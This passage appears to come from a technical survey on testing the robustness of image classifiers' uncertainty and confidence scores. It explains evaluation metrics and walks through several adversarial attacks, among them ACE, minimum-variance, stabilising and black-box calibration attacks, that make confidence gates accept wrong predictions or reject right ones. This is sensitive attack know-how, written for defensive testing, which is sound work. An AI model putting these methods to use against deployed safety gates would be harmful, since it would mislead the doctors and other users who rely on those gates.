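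Some methods train a network to output this third level directly, as a distribution over possible probabilities. Bengs and colleagues show that a common way of training such networks rewards false certainty. Suppose a model gives equal weight to two probabilities of heads, 0.5 and 0.9. If the coin lands heads, the squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. A model that puts all its weight on the mean, 0.7, has an error of 0.09. If the coin lands tails, the first model's average error is 0.53 and the second's error is 0.49. The single value has the lower error either way, so training pushes the model towards full certainty, whether it has seen ten tosses or ten thousand. Some methods add a penalty for certainty, but the reported uncertainty then depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

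Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether a better training objective could solve this. For ordinary probabilities, objectives called proper scoring rules, such as squared error, give a model its best expected result when it reports its actual estimate. Bengs and colleagues proved that no such rule exists for the third level under either of two sets of conditions. These conditions don't cover every possible objective, so the proof doesn't rule out all of them. They explain that training would need a sample of different true probabilities for the same input, but each input has only one. They conclude that learning epistemic uncertainty requires a prior, an assumption about which probabilities are plausible before any data arrive, and that the prior affects the answer.

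Researchers also disagree about what "epistemic uncertainty" means. Suppose the data have ruled out all but two models, which predict opposite diagnoses with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of plausible models left. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes this conflict.

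*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that two other common definitions of epistemic uncertainty can't both hold. One is disagreement, measured by the information that the label and the model share, and the other is whatever disappears with more training data. In the paper's counterexample, an unknown yes-or-no fact decides the label, and the usual kind of data never reveals it. No amount of that data lowers the disagreement from its maximum, but one observation of a different kind removes it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) recommends that researchers who call uncertainty reducible state the resource that would reduce it, such as more data or additional features.

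Epistemic scores have no agreed true value, so researchers usually judge them by how well they perform a task, such as spotting images unlike the training data. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen methods on several tasks. Its own standard was regret, the extra error a model makes compared with the best possible predictor. If people split 60 to 40 on an image's label, even the best predictor is wrong 40% of the time. A model that picks the less popular label is wrong 60% of the time, so its regret is 0.2.

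On CIFAR-10H, the ranking of methods by regret was almost unrelated to their ranking at spotting unfamiliar images. The correlation was 0.18 for images fairly similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. The regret ranking closely matched the ranking at withholding predictions likely to be wrong (correlation 0.96), but on a dataset of tree images this correlation fell to 0.25 when the networks trained on the share of human labels each class received. Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers must say which decision an epistemic score is meant to support.

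Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, object to regret as the target because a model can have zero regret in a region where it has no data, if its prediction there happens to match the true probability. Their target instead averages the model's excess error over the functions that remain plausible given the training data.

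To compute this target, Wizgall and colleagues kept the real inputs of 13 datasets and generated artificial outcomes from known families of functions. The epistemic scores of 17 methods correlated with the target at between 0.16 and 0.69. In a separate test, they trained models on white wines and checked whether the epistemic scores were higher for red ones. The two methods that had come closest to the target both reached an AUROC of 0.98. When the red and white wines were equally far from the training data, their AUROCs fell to 0.53 and 0.55, close to chance.

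Regret seems the better standard for a gate, which needs to stop the predictions that are actually bad. The target of Wizgall and colleagues fits better when the question is whether the model's uncertainty matches its evidence, but that target depends on the chosen family of functions, and nobody can compute it for real data. On a real system, a tester can therefore show that an attack moved an epistemic score and that the decisions based on it got worse, but not that the score moved further from its true value.

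### Right answers with misleading scores

Ledda and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to manipulate the uncertainty "regardless of the correctness of the prediction". Such an attack can also do harm when the prediction is right. Suppose a model gives ten scans a confidence of 0.6 and is right about six of them, and an attack raises all ten scores to 0.99. The four wrong results now look safe, and the scores on the six right results are misleading too, because the model's record on such scans doesn't justify near-certainty. A doctor who sees only those six would learn to trust a score of 0.99 on scans that the model gets wrong four times in ten.

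An underconfidence attack does harm when the model's prediction is right, but it may help when the prediction is wrong, because low confidence can send the mistake to a doctor. Testers should therefore attack both right and wrong predictions, as Obadinma and colleagues do, and report the two groups separately. If an inversion attack lowers confidence by 0.2 on 500 correct predictions and raises it by 0.2 on 500 wrong ones, the average confidence over all 1,000 doesn't change.

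## Measuring how far an attack has damaged the score

Consider a classifier with ten classes that has made ten predictions. Seven are correct, with confidences of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60. Three are wrong, with confidences of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50. A gate with a threshold of 0.75 accepts six predictions, all correct, and defers the other four. Three attacks could damage these scores without changing a label:

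- Squeezing shrinks each score's distance to 1 fivefold, so 0.80 becomes 0.96 and 0.50 becomes 0.90.
- Halving divides every score by two, so the highest becomes 0.475.
- Inversion gives the wrong predictions the three highest scores (0.95, 0.92 and 0.90) and leaves the other seven scores to the correct predictions.

### Ranking

AUROC compares every correct prediction with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the correct prediction has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

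The example has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The wrong prediction scores higher in only one pair (0.70 against 0.60), so the AUROC is 20/21, or about 0.95. Squeezing and halving don't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same. But the gate accepts all ten predictions after squeezing and none after halving. Inversion lowers the AUROC to 0. The gate still accepts six predictions, but three of them are now wrong.

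An AUROC of 0 is the worst possible result for a gate, but the score still separates errors from correct answers perfectly, only in the wrong order. A defender who discovered this could reverse the score. Reversing it wouldn't help at an AUROC of 0.5, where the score carries no usable ranking.

AUROC also ignores how many predictions are wrong. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that some scoring methods change the classifier itself. A method that lowers accuracy may add errors that are easy to spot, which can raise its AUROC. This can mislead a tester who compares a defended model with an undefended one, but it doesn't affect a comparison of one model before and after an attack that leaves its predictions unchanged.

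An attacker who doesn't know which predictions are correct can use the model's confidence as a guide, lowering the high scores and raising the low ones. If this exactly reverses the ranking, every pair that was in the right order is put in the wrong order and vice versa, so an AUROC of A becomes 1 − A. In the example, it falls from 20/21 to 1/21. It doesn't reach 0 because the reversal corrects the one pair that was in the wrong order at the start.

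The value 1 − A, where A is the clean AUROC, gives a reference point for label-free results. If the clean AUROC was 0.70, an attacked AUROC of 0.30 is a full reversal, even though a label-aware attack might bring it near 0. The more informative the clean score, the further this attacker can lower AUROC. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) reports one case in which a label-free attack lowered AUROC from 0.81 to 0.29, where an exact reversal would have given 0.19. The value 1 − A is not a strict limit, since an attacker with some other clue to the right answers could go lower.

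### Risk and coverage

To draw a risk-coverage curve, the tester sorts the predictions by confidence and accepts them one at a time from the top. Coverage is the share accepted so far, and risk is the error rate among them. *ShiftGuard* (2026) computes the area under the curve as the average of these risks:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

where R_k is the error rate among the k most confident predictions. In the example the first six risks are 0 and the last four are 1/7, 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, which gives an AURC of 0.079. Inversion raises it to 0.629. Squeezing and halving don't change it, since it depends only on the order.

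An overconfidence attack can push many scores to exactly 1, which creates ties. For tied predictions, *ShiftGuard* averages the risk over random orderings, because otherwise the result would depend on the order of the predictions in the file.

Even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.065 here, because three predictions are wrong and full coverage includes them. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, corrects for this with a relative AURC:

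relative AURC = (AURC − best possible AURC) / (AURC of a random ranking − best possible AURC)

A perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The example scores 0.06 before the attack and 2.4 after inversion.

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure in 2022 because it combines accuracy and ranking in one number. Three of the four authors later helped write *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which rejects AURC, arguing that it gives far too much weight to errors at the top of the ranking. An error on the most confident prediction counts in every risk, including R₁, which is calculated from that prediction alone. In a list of ten predictions, such an error adds 0.293 to the AURC, while an error in last place adds 0.01.

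*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives an error's weight in large datasets as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with lower confidence. The weight is 0.7 for an error in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the edge of the top 1%.

Two more attacks on the ten predictions show the effect. The first raises the confidence of one wrong prediction from 0.70 to 0.99, and the second raises the confidence of all three wrong predictions, to 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82. Both leave an AUROC of 14/21, or 0.67. The AURC is 0.324 after the first attack and 0.166 after the second, so the first looks about twice as harmful. But the second does more harm at the gate of 0.75, where one of the seven accepted predictions is wrong after the first attack and three of the nine are wrong after the second. The AURC ranking would suit a gate that accepts only the most confident tenth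 of predictions.

Traub and colleagues propose a different area, called AUGRC. At each threshold it counts the predictions that are both wrong and accepted as a share of *all* predictions, and not only of the accepted ones. For ordinary right-or-wrong errors it depends only on AUROC and accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

The example has an AUGRC of 0.055, which rises to 0.255 after inversion. The AUGRC is 0.115 after either of the two extra attacks, so it doesn't exaggerate the single change, but it can't distinguish the two attacks.

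When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, AURC favoured the method whose accuracy and confidence ranking were both worse. A few very confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images caused this. A tester who reports AURC should therefore check the most confident errors by hand before attributing them to an attack.

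More recent criticism concerns what all these areas leave out. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, object that AURC treats every error alike, although a wrong medication dose does more harm than a slip in a practice algebra problem. They give each question its own error cost L, count a correct answer as +1 and charge a cost C for an unnecessary refusal. The model should then answer only if its chance of being right is at least

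(L − C) / (1 + L)

With C set to 2, as in Lei and colleagues' main tests, a question with an error cost of 5 needs a confidence of 0.50, and one with a cost of 20 needs 0.86. An attacker who raises confidence only on the errors with the highest costs could do great damage while barely changing AURC. The costs are debatable, since they derived them from language models' judgments about which mistakes would be worse and had humans check a sample.

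*ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for detecting shadows in overhead images, addresses AURC's insensitivity to changes of scale by replacing the right-or-wrong error with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. The loss of performance under geographic transfer was 0.136 with the ordinary AURC and 0.315 with the new version. *ShadowTransfer* concludes that the ordinary AURC captures less than half of the damage, but the two numbers have different units, so their ratio doesn't show what share it misses.

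### Calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The signed version drops the absolute value:

signed ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × (accuracy − average confidence)

The signed version subtracts confidence from accuracy, so a negative result means overconfidence and a positive one means underconfidence. Ledda and colleagues, who proposed it in their study of adversarial training, print the formula as confidence minus accuracy, but they treat negative values as overconfidence in their text and tables.

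The signed ECE as defined here doesn't depend on the bins, because the sum always equals overall accuracy minus overall average confidence. In the example that is 0.70 − 0.765 = −0.065, a slight overconfidence. It changes to −0.253 after squeezing and to +0.318 after halving. After inversion it is still −0.065, because the attack only moved the same ten scores to different predictions. Because the signed ECE can stay the same under an attack, it must always be reported with the ordinary ECE.

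The ordinary ECE depends on the choice of bins. With one bin on each side of the gate's threshold, the example has an ECE of 0.205 before any attack and 0.253 after squeezing. With ten bins of equal width, the ECE before the attack is 0.285, and squeezing seems to improve calibration. But none of those ten bins holds more than three predictions, which is too few to estimate a bin's accuracy reliably. A real test needs many predictions per bin and the same bins before and after the attack.

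The highest possible ECE follows from the range of the scores. Suppose a classifier with K classes has accuracy q. The most an attacker can do to a wrong prediction is raise its confidence to 1, a gap of 1. The top probability cannot fall below 1/K, so the most the attacker can do to a correct prediction is create a gap of 1 − 1/K. Wrong predictions make up 1 − q of the total and correct ones make up q:

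ECE = (1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

No other set of scores can give a higher ECE, because mixing correct and wrong predictions in one bin only lets their gaps cancel. Obadinma and colleagues state this maximum for their strongest inversion attack. It is 1 − 0.7/10 = 0.93 for the example and 0.55 for a two-class model with 90% accuracy. An attacked ECE of 0.50 would therefore be mild for the first model but close to the maximum for the second.

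Attacks that only raise or only lower confidence have a lower maximum ECE. Raising every confidence to 1 gives an ECE of 1 − q, and lowering every confidence to 1/K gives q − 1/K. An overconfidence attack on an accurate model can therefore look harmless. When Obadinma and colleagues raised a traffic-sign classifier's average confidence to 99.8%, its ECE reached only 0.029, because 97.2% of its predictions were correct. But the few wrong predictions had become almost impossible for a gate to catch.

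In practice, an attack can also fall well short of the ceiling. On a 100-class model with 88.1% accuracy, the ceiling is an ECE of 0.99, but Obadinma and colleagues measured 0.606. They attribute this to the limited number of search steps, but their objective may also explain it. To lower confidence, the search shrinks the top class's lead over the runner-up and stops when the lead is below 0.01. Both classes can still have probabilities near 0.5 at that point, far above the minimum confidence of 0.01 for 100 classes. If every correct prediction stopped at 0.5 confidence and every wrong one reached 1, the ECE would be 0.56, close to the measured value. A different objective might therefore raise the ECE more than extra steps would.

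The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong prediction at 0.70 adds 0.49 to the sum, and a correct one at 0.95 adds 0.0025. Galil and El-Yaniv use the multiclass form, which adds up the squared distances across all classes.

The Brier score responds to both ranking and calibration, and Jaeger and colleagues criticise such measures for mixing the two. In the example it rises from 0.130 to 0.253 after squeezing and 0.262 after halving. The two results are almost the same, although one attack makes the gate accept everything and the other makes it accept nothing. The Brier score and ECE also apply only to scores meant as probabilities, so neither can be used on the raw variance over dropout passes.

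### Errors at the gate's own threshold

For a system already in use, the most direct measure is how many predictions its gate accepts during the attack, and how many of those are wrong. The tester sets the gate's threshold on clean data and doesn't change it during the attack. Khanmohammadi and colleagues, for example, fix the threshold at the value where the gate accepts 10% of wrong answers on clean data.

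Adjusting the threshold would hide some of the damage. After squeezing, a new threshold of 0.95 would make the gate accept the same six correct predictions as before. But the people running the system would know to choose 0.95 only if they had noticed the attack.

The tester should report the share of predictions accepted as well as the error rate among them. After halving, the gate accepts nothing, so the error rate is undefined, and recording it as zero would make a useless system look perfect.

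The error rate among accepted predictions also depends on the share of wrong predictions in the test set. If a gate accepts 80% of correct predictions and 20% of wrong ones, that error rate is 20% when half of all predictions are wrong and 2.7% when 10% are wrong. AUROC would be the same in both cases. Khanmohammadi and colleagues test on balanced sets and then reweight the gate results to each model's natural error rate, which lets them check whether the attacked gate is worse than no gate.

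| Measure | Before | Squeezed | Halved | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| AURC | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.629 |
| Signed ECE | −0.065 | −0.253 | +0.318 | −0.065 |
| ECE, two bins | 0.205 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.395 |
| Brier score | 0.130 | 0.253 | 0.262 | 0.334 |
| Accepted at 0.75 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong among accepted | 0 | 3 | None accepted | 3 |

An attack can therefore break the correlation between confidence and correctness, which AUROC and AURC detect, or shift the scores relative to the gate's threshold, which neither metric can detect. A test that measures only one of these effects can miss an attack that completely disables the gate. A reasonable minimum is to report AUROC, signed ECE and the results at the deployed threshold.

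### The uncertainty span

All of the measures so far describe one particular attack. The uncertainty span, which Ledda and colleagues introduced, describes everything an attacker could do to the score of one input within the budget:

span(x) = max U(x + δ) − min U(x + δ), for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here U is the uncertainty score, for which Ledda and colleagues use entropy. An underconfidence attack finds the maximum of U and an overconfidence attack finds the minimum. (The labels under their formula are swapped.) If an attacker can move the entropy of a scan's prediction anywhere between 0.2 and 1.5, its span is 1.3. If a gate defers predictions with entropy above 0.7, the attacker can choose whether it defers this one.

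The mean uncertainty span (MUS) averages the span over a dataset. A second version averages the squared spans, to penalise large spans more heavily. If every input has a span of 0.5, the mean is 0.5 and the mean square is 0.25. If half the inputs have a span of 0 and half have a span of 1, the mean and the mean square are both 0.5.

A tester can measure the span without correct labels or guessing which direction the attacker will choose. But entropy can reach 2.3 with ten classes and 6.9 with a thousand, so a span of 1 means something different in each case. The span can also be smaller if the attack must preserve the model's prediction. A tester can measure the span for such attacks by rejecting any perturbation that changes the predicted label.

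Whether a large span breaks the ranking depends on how far apart the scores were at the start. According to Khanmohammadi and colleagues, if no attack can move any score by more than γ, a correct prediction that leads a wrong one by more than 2γ stays ahead. In the example, 17 of the 21 pairs have a lead above 0.12, so a γ of 0.06 guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.81. With a γ of 0.16, only nine pairs meet this condition, and the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.43, which is below chance.

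### Checks on the test itself

A weak attack and a strong score produce the same numbers, so a tester needs evidence that the attack was carried out properly.

The baseline for comparison is the same measures taken on the same inputs with an attack budget of zero. Galil and El-Yaniv report this baseline above the results for every attack, together with the accuracy. For an ordinary network, the accuracy is the same at every budget, such as 76.01% for one model. For Monte Carlo dropout, it varies slightly, from 71.58% to 71.72% in one case, because the random passes differ between runs. The tester should measure this variation without an attack before treating a small change as damage.

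The correctness labels must also stay fixed. The tester marks each prediction right or wrong once, then runs the model again on the saved, altered input to confirm that the prediction hasn't changed. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did this for 12,000 answers and excluded the 41 that had changed. Because a model had marked the answers, they compared its marks with a person's on 300 of them. The marks agreed on 297, and the marking model had rejected the other three, which the person accepted.

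Evaluators should report which inputs the attack altered. When the search finds no harmful change, the input usually keeps its original score, which makes the attack look weaker. Under the stricter of two rules for keeping the answer stable, this happened in 39.1% of Khanmohammadi and colleagues' cases, and excluding those cases lowered the median attacked AUROC by a further 0.138. Results for all inputs and results for only the altered ones measure different things, so both are useful. The size of the changes also matters, because it can be smaller than the nominal budget. Galil and El-Yaniv halve perturbations that would change the label, so a nominal budget of 0.05 produced an average perturbation of only 0.021 on one model.

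The search must also run long enough. Ledda and colleagues used 150 steps and checked that the attacker's objective had stopped improving on every example. Another check is to increase the budget, because a larger budget allows everything that a smaller one does, so the best attack can't become weaker. Galil and El-Yaniv found that at high coverage a budget of 0.005 sometimes did more harm than 0.05. They suspect that their method's single large step overshot, and suggest taking many smaller steps instead. Repeating the attack with different random seeds shows how much the result varies by chance.

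Some models have gradients that don't lead the search toward damaging perturbations. Of the 15 CIFAR-10 models that Ledda and colleagues attacked, Kang2021Stable had by far the smallest mean span and seemed the hardest to manipulate. They marked the result as unreliable. The model contains a neural ordinary differential equation, a component known to interfere with gradient-based attacks, and the best attack on its predictions had used perturbations made on another model. A tester who sees unusual robustness should try perturbations transferred from other models and attacks that only query the model. If either does more damage than the white-box attack with the same budget, the white-box search has failed.

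Finally, the attack should target the score that the gate uses. Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked token probability and applied the altered images to a gate that reads the model's internal activations. The gate became worse than no gate in 8 of 12 tests, and in all 12 when they attacked the gate's own score. But the direct attack is not always the strongest. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that decides whether to accept each prediction. With one version of the network, attacking that output raised the error rate among accepted predictions from 0.67% to 7.72%, while attacking the softmax score raised it to 8.29%. They suggest that an attack on the softmax score affects the distance to the decision boundary more directly. A tester should therefore attack both the gate's own score and the alternative, and report the more harmful result.

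## Testing image classifiers

A tester evaluates an image classifier's uncertainty score by searching for the most damaging change within the budget. Researchers developed the main search methods between 2020 and 2024, on networks that were standard at the time. Some are allowed to change the predicted label, while others must preserve it.

### Attacks that may change the prediction

In 2023, Ledda and colleagues ran several overconfidence attacks on CIFAR-10, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, against Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of five networks. Their *minimum variance attack* makes the passes or networks agree:

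minimise (average of ‖pₛ‖²) − ‖average of pₛ‖²

where pₛ is the list of class probabilities from pass *s* on the altered image. Suppose two passes give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). The squared lengths are 0.82 and 0.50, which average 0.66. The average list, (0.7, 0.3), has a squared length of 0.58, so the variance is 0.08. If an altered image makes both passes give (0.7, 0.3), the variance is 0. The entropy is still high, however, because the passes have only agreed to be unsure.

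The *auto-target attack* adapts Carlini and Wagner's method for getting past the dropout detector. It picks the most likely wrong class and raises that class's average probability over all passes. If the average gets close to 1, the probability in every pass must be close to 1 too, so the variance falls. But the variance rises first, because the prediction has to cross the decision boundary. The table shows this for three passes and two classes. The first column gives the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's.

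| Stage | Logit gap on each pass | Probability of the wrong class | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | −4, −3, −2 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 | 0.0018 |
| At the boundary | −1, 0, 1 | 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 | 0.0356 |
| Auto-target attack | 4, 5, 6 | 0.982, 0.993, 0.998 | 0.00004 |
| Stabilising attack | −6, −5, −4 | 0.002, 0.007, 0.018 | 0.00004 |

The logits differ by the same amount at every stage, but softmax turns those differences into large differences in probability near the boundary and very small ones far from it.

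The *stabilising attack* avoids the boundary by raising the probability of the class the model already favours. In the table, it reaches the same low variance as the auto-target attack but moves the logit gap by 2 instead of 8. It also lowers the entropy, which the minimum variance attack does not always do. In the CIFAR-10 tests, it lowered both variance and entropy more than the other two attacks did. Neither it nor the minimum variance attack reduced accuracy, even though both could change the predictions.

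A tester who adapts an ordinary attack should also check which image the software saves. Standard attack software saves any misclassified image as a success, but that image may lie just past the decision boundary, where uncertainty is highest. When Ledda and colleagues instead saved the image with the lowest uncertainty so far, uncertainty fell steadily as the budget grew.

An ordinary misclassification attack can lower or raise a model's uncertainty. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), three such attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, lowered its entropy on most of 16 datasets. The attacks used a budget of 1/255 and 100 steps. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), an attack on one image raised the uncertainty from 0.222 to 2.454 with a budget of 0.02, and to 5.614 with 0.03. One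 image is weak evidence of the typical effect, but the contrast between the two results is a reason not to use an ordinary attack to test an uncertainty score.

Ordinary attacks also make the results harder to interpret. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), a 100-step attack lowered an adversarially trained model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.1% to 54.4% and raised its selective classification AURC, multiplied by 100, from 3.4 to 23.6. Much of that increase comes from lost accuracy, because the AURC of a random ranking equals the error rate, which rose from 14.9% to 45.6%. The AUROC fell only from 0.868 to 0.777. These figures measure how well the score flags errors that an attack has caused, but not how far an attacker could move the score.

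**DUQ.** For deterministic uncertainty quantification, the attack moves the image's features towards the nearest class centre. (The printed objective minimises the kernel K, which would move them away, but the text describes the correct direction.)

On images from unfamiliar classes, small perturbations quickly made the DUQ score less useful, but larger ones did not make it useless. Ledda and colleagues suggest that such images start too far from every centre. Another explanation is that the search may have been too short. It took ten steps of 0.001, which can move a pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255. If the steps and budgets are on the same scale, the search could use only about a third of the 8/255 budget. A tester should repeat this attack with more steps before crediting DUQ with any robustness.

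**Segmentation.** A segmentation model assigns a class and an uncertainty score to every pixel. Ledda and colleagues attacked a model trained on everyday photographs with a budget of 2/255. The minimum variance attack lowered the uncertainty overall, but less along the edges of objects, where the predicted class changes. They therefore designed an attack that pushes every pixel towards the most common class in the predicted map, usually the background. This removed the edges, and the uncertainty fell everywhere.

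The attack was demonstrated on two example images. It also erases the objects from the prediction, so a doctor looking for a tumour would see an empty map with low uncertainty. This failure is serious, but the attack can't be used in a test that requires the prediction to stay unchanged.

### Low uncertainty and reversed rankings

Ledda and colleagues define an attack as successful if it breaks the link between uncertainty and error, but most of their results report average uncertainty. That average can fall without changing how the images rank by uncertainty.

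A second experiment did show a reversed ranking. It mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the models had never seen. Without an attack, the models were more uncertain about the unfamiliar images and rejected them first. With a large enough attack budget, they rejected the familiar ones first. But the attack altered only the unfamiliar images, which a ten-class model can't label correctly. It was therefore only half of an inversion attack, because it raised confidence on wrong predictions but did not lower it on correct ones.

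Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues had already attacked uncertainty scores in both directions in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020). They tested Dirichlet-based models, which output a positive number for each class that acts like a count of supporting examples. Outputs of (9, 1) and (90, 10) both give the first class a probability of 0.9, but the second represents ten times as much evidence. The uncertainty score falls as the evidence grows, so an attacker can change the score without changing the predicted probabilities.

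Kopetzki and colleagues tested how well models could separate familiar CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. One model, PostNet, scored 81.8 without an attack. Changing the images by an L2 distance of 0.5 lowered this to 22.4 when the attack made the CIFAR-10 images look uncertain, and to 23.3 when it made the house numbers look certain. Another model, DDNet, fell from 82.8 to 15.4 under both attacks at larger distances. A completely reversed ranking would also score 15.4 if they used the standard test sets, of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 house numbers, and treated CIFAR-10 as the class to detect.

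Each of these tests altered only one group, which fits an attacker who submits strange images while other people submit ordinary ones. To cover an attacker who controls the whole stream but can't tell which images are unfamiliar, the tester should alter every image in the same direction and check whether the ranking still holds.

### ACE, an inversion attack that keeps the label

The method that Galil and El-Yaniv published in 2021 is called ACE, short for Attack on Confidence Estimation. It processes one image at a time:

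1. Ask the model for its prediction, and compare it with the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of the confidence in that prediction, using the model itself or a substitute, and keep only the sign for each pixel value.
3. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers confidence. If it is wrong, move in the direction that raises confidence.
4. Ask the model for its prediction on the altered image. If the label is the same, stop and keep the image.
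5. If the label has changed, halve ε and try again from the original image, up to 15 times in total. If every attempt fails, return the original.

ACE starts with an ε of 0.05, then tries 0.025, then 0.0125, and would reach about 0.000003 on the fifteenth attempt. Halving matters mainly for correct predictions, because lowering their confidence moves them towards the decision boundary, and too large a step would cross it. The direction never changes, so ACE computes only one gradient per image. A black-box attacker with good substitute models needs at most 16 queries, and each query only has to return a label.

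Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In the black-box tests, they used ten ResNet50 networks as the substitute. When the target was another ResNet50, the attack raised its AURC (multiplied by 1,000) from 69.9 to 456.6, while its accuracy stayed at 76.01%. A random ranking would score 240 for a model this accurate, so the attacked confidence scores were much worse than having none. A ranking that put every error first would score about 582.

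ResNet50 was an easier target because the attacker's substitutes had the same architecture. The same substitutes produced results between 298 and 360 on the other four networks. These are still worse than random rankings, but a tester who reports only the ResNet50 figure would overstate what an attacker can do when the substitutes' architecture differs from the target's.

With the smallest budget, 0.0005, the black-box attack doubled the ResNet50's AURC to 141.9, though saving the image to an 8-bit file would remove a change that small. At 0.005, slightly more than one 8-bit step, the AURC reached 436.9. In one example, a network labelled both a tank and a pair of binoculars as tanks, and after the attack it was more confident about the binoculars than about the tank.

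ACE also worked against Monte Carlo dropout, but it did somewhat less damage than it did to the softmax scores of the same networks. Under a black-box attack with a budget of 0.05, a MobileNetV2 network's AURC rose to 275 with dropout and 318 without it. Running 30 dropout passes instead of 10 made almost no difference.

The attack that raised SelectiveNet's error rate among accepted predictions from 0.67% to 8.29% came close to the worst possible result. The model's overall error rate was 6.46%, and its gate accepted 77.8% of the images. If the gate had accepted every error, the rate among accepted predictions would have been 6.46 / 0.778, or 8.30%. Almost every error therefore passed the gate, and accepting all predictions would have given users a lower error rate.

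### Four calibration attacks

ACE changes every pixel value once, using a gradient to choose the direction. Obadinma and colleagues used a black-box method called Square Attack, which needs no gradients or substitute models. It adds a square patch of changes at a random position, queries the model, and keeps the patch only if the objective has improved and the label is the same. This takes more queries than ACE, and each query must return confidence scores.

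The *underconfidence attack* minimises the top class's lead over the runner-up, and the *overconfidence attack* maximises the top class's probability. The *maximum miscalibration attack*, an inversion attack, applies the first to correct predictions and the second to wrong ones. The *random confidence attack* picks a random target confidence for each image and moves the score towards it.

Each attack ran for up to 1,000 iterations on 500 images, with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 intensity levels in an 8-bit image. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

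| Attack | Average confidence | ECE | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | – |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 74 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 16 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 73 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 69 |

A test needs a limit higher than the average number of queries, because the ECE kept rising until about 500 iterations. Larger models generally took more queries to attack, but their final ECE was not consistently lower.

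The overconfidence attack needs the fewest queries in the table, with a median of one per image, but only because many predictions started close to full confidence. For a fairer comparison, Obadinma and colleagues selected images with a confidence of about 0.9 and tried to move each one by 0.1. Lowering the confidence took 8.5 queries on average and raising it took 36.5. Starting from 0.8, the averages were 6.5 to lower it and 9.8 to raise it. The difference was larger for a vision transformer, a different type of network, where lowering the confidence from 0.9 took 20 queries and raising it took 884.

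The shape of the softmax function explains at least part of this difference. With two classes, lowering confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 changes the logit gap by 0.81, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99, the average that the attack reached, changes the gap by 2.40. Starting from 0.8, lowering confidence to 0.7 changes the gap by 0.54, and raising it to 0.9 changes it by 0.81. The two directions should therefore differ more at 0.9 than at 0.8, as they did. Because equal changes in confidence can require different changes in the logits, the test doesn't show that networks are harder to make overconfident for some deeper reason.

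A gate's threshold also affects whether it is easier for an attacker to raise a score above it or lower one below it. An attacker who can cross the threshold by raising a score from 0.88 to 0.91 needs only a small change. Testers should measure how many queries it takes to cross the deployed threshold in each direction.

The overconfidence attack improved the vision transformer's calibration on CIFAR-100 because the model had been underconfident, with an accuracy of 93.5% and an average confidence of 88.2%. The attack raised the average confidence to 97.4% and lowered the ECE from 0.064 to 0.043.

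Hardened models, too, need tests for both overconfidence and underconfidence. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025), models trained to address only overconfidence were more sensitive than ordinary models to an attack designed to expose underconfidence.

Obadinma and colleagues also built a white-box version with PGD. Its maximum miscalibration attack raised the ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-100 to only 0.187, compared with 0.606 for the black-box version, although the white-box version should have been stronger. They explain that the most effective steps often changed the label, so the attack had to reject them. To avoid this, they randomly dropped most of the pixel changes from each step of the underconfidence attack, which also weakened it.

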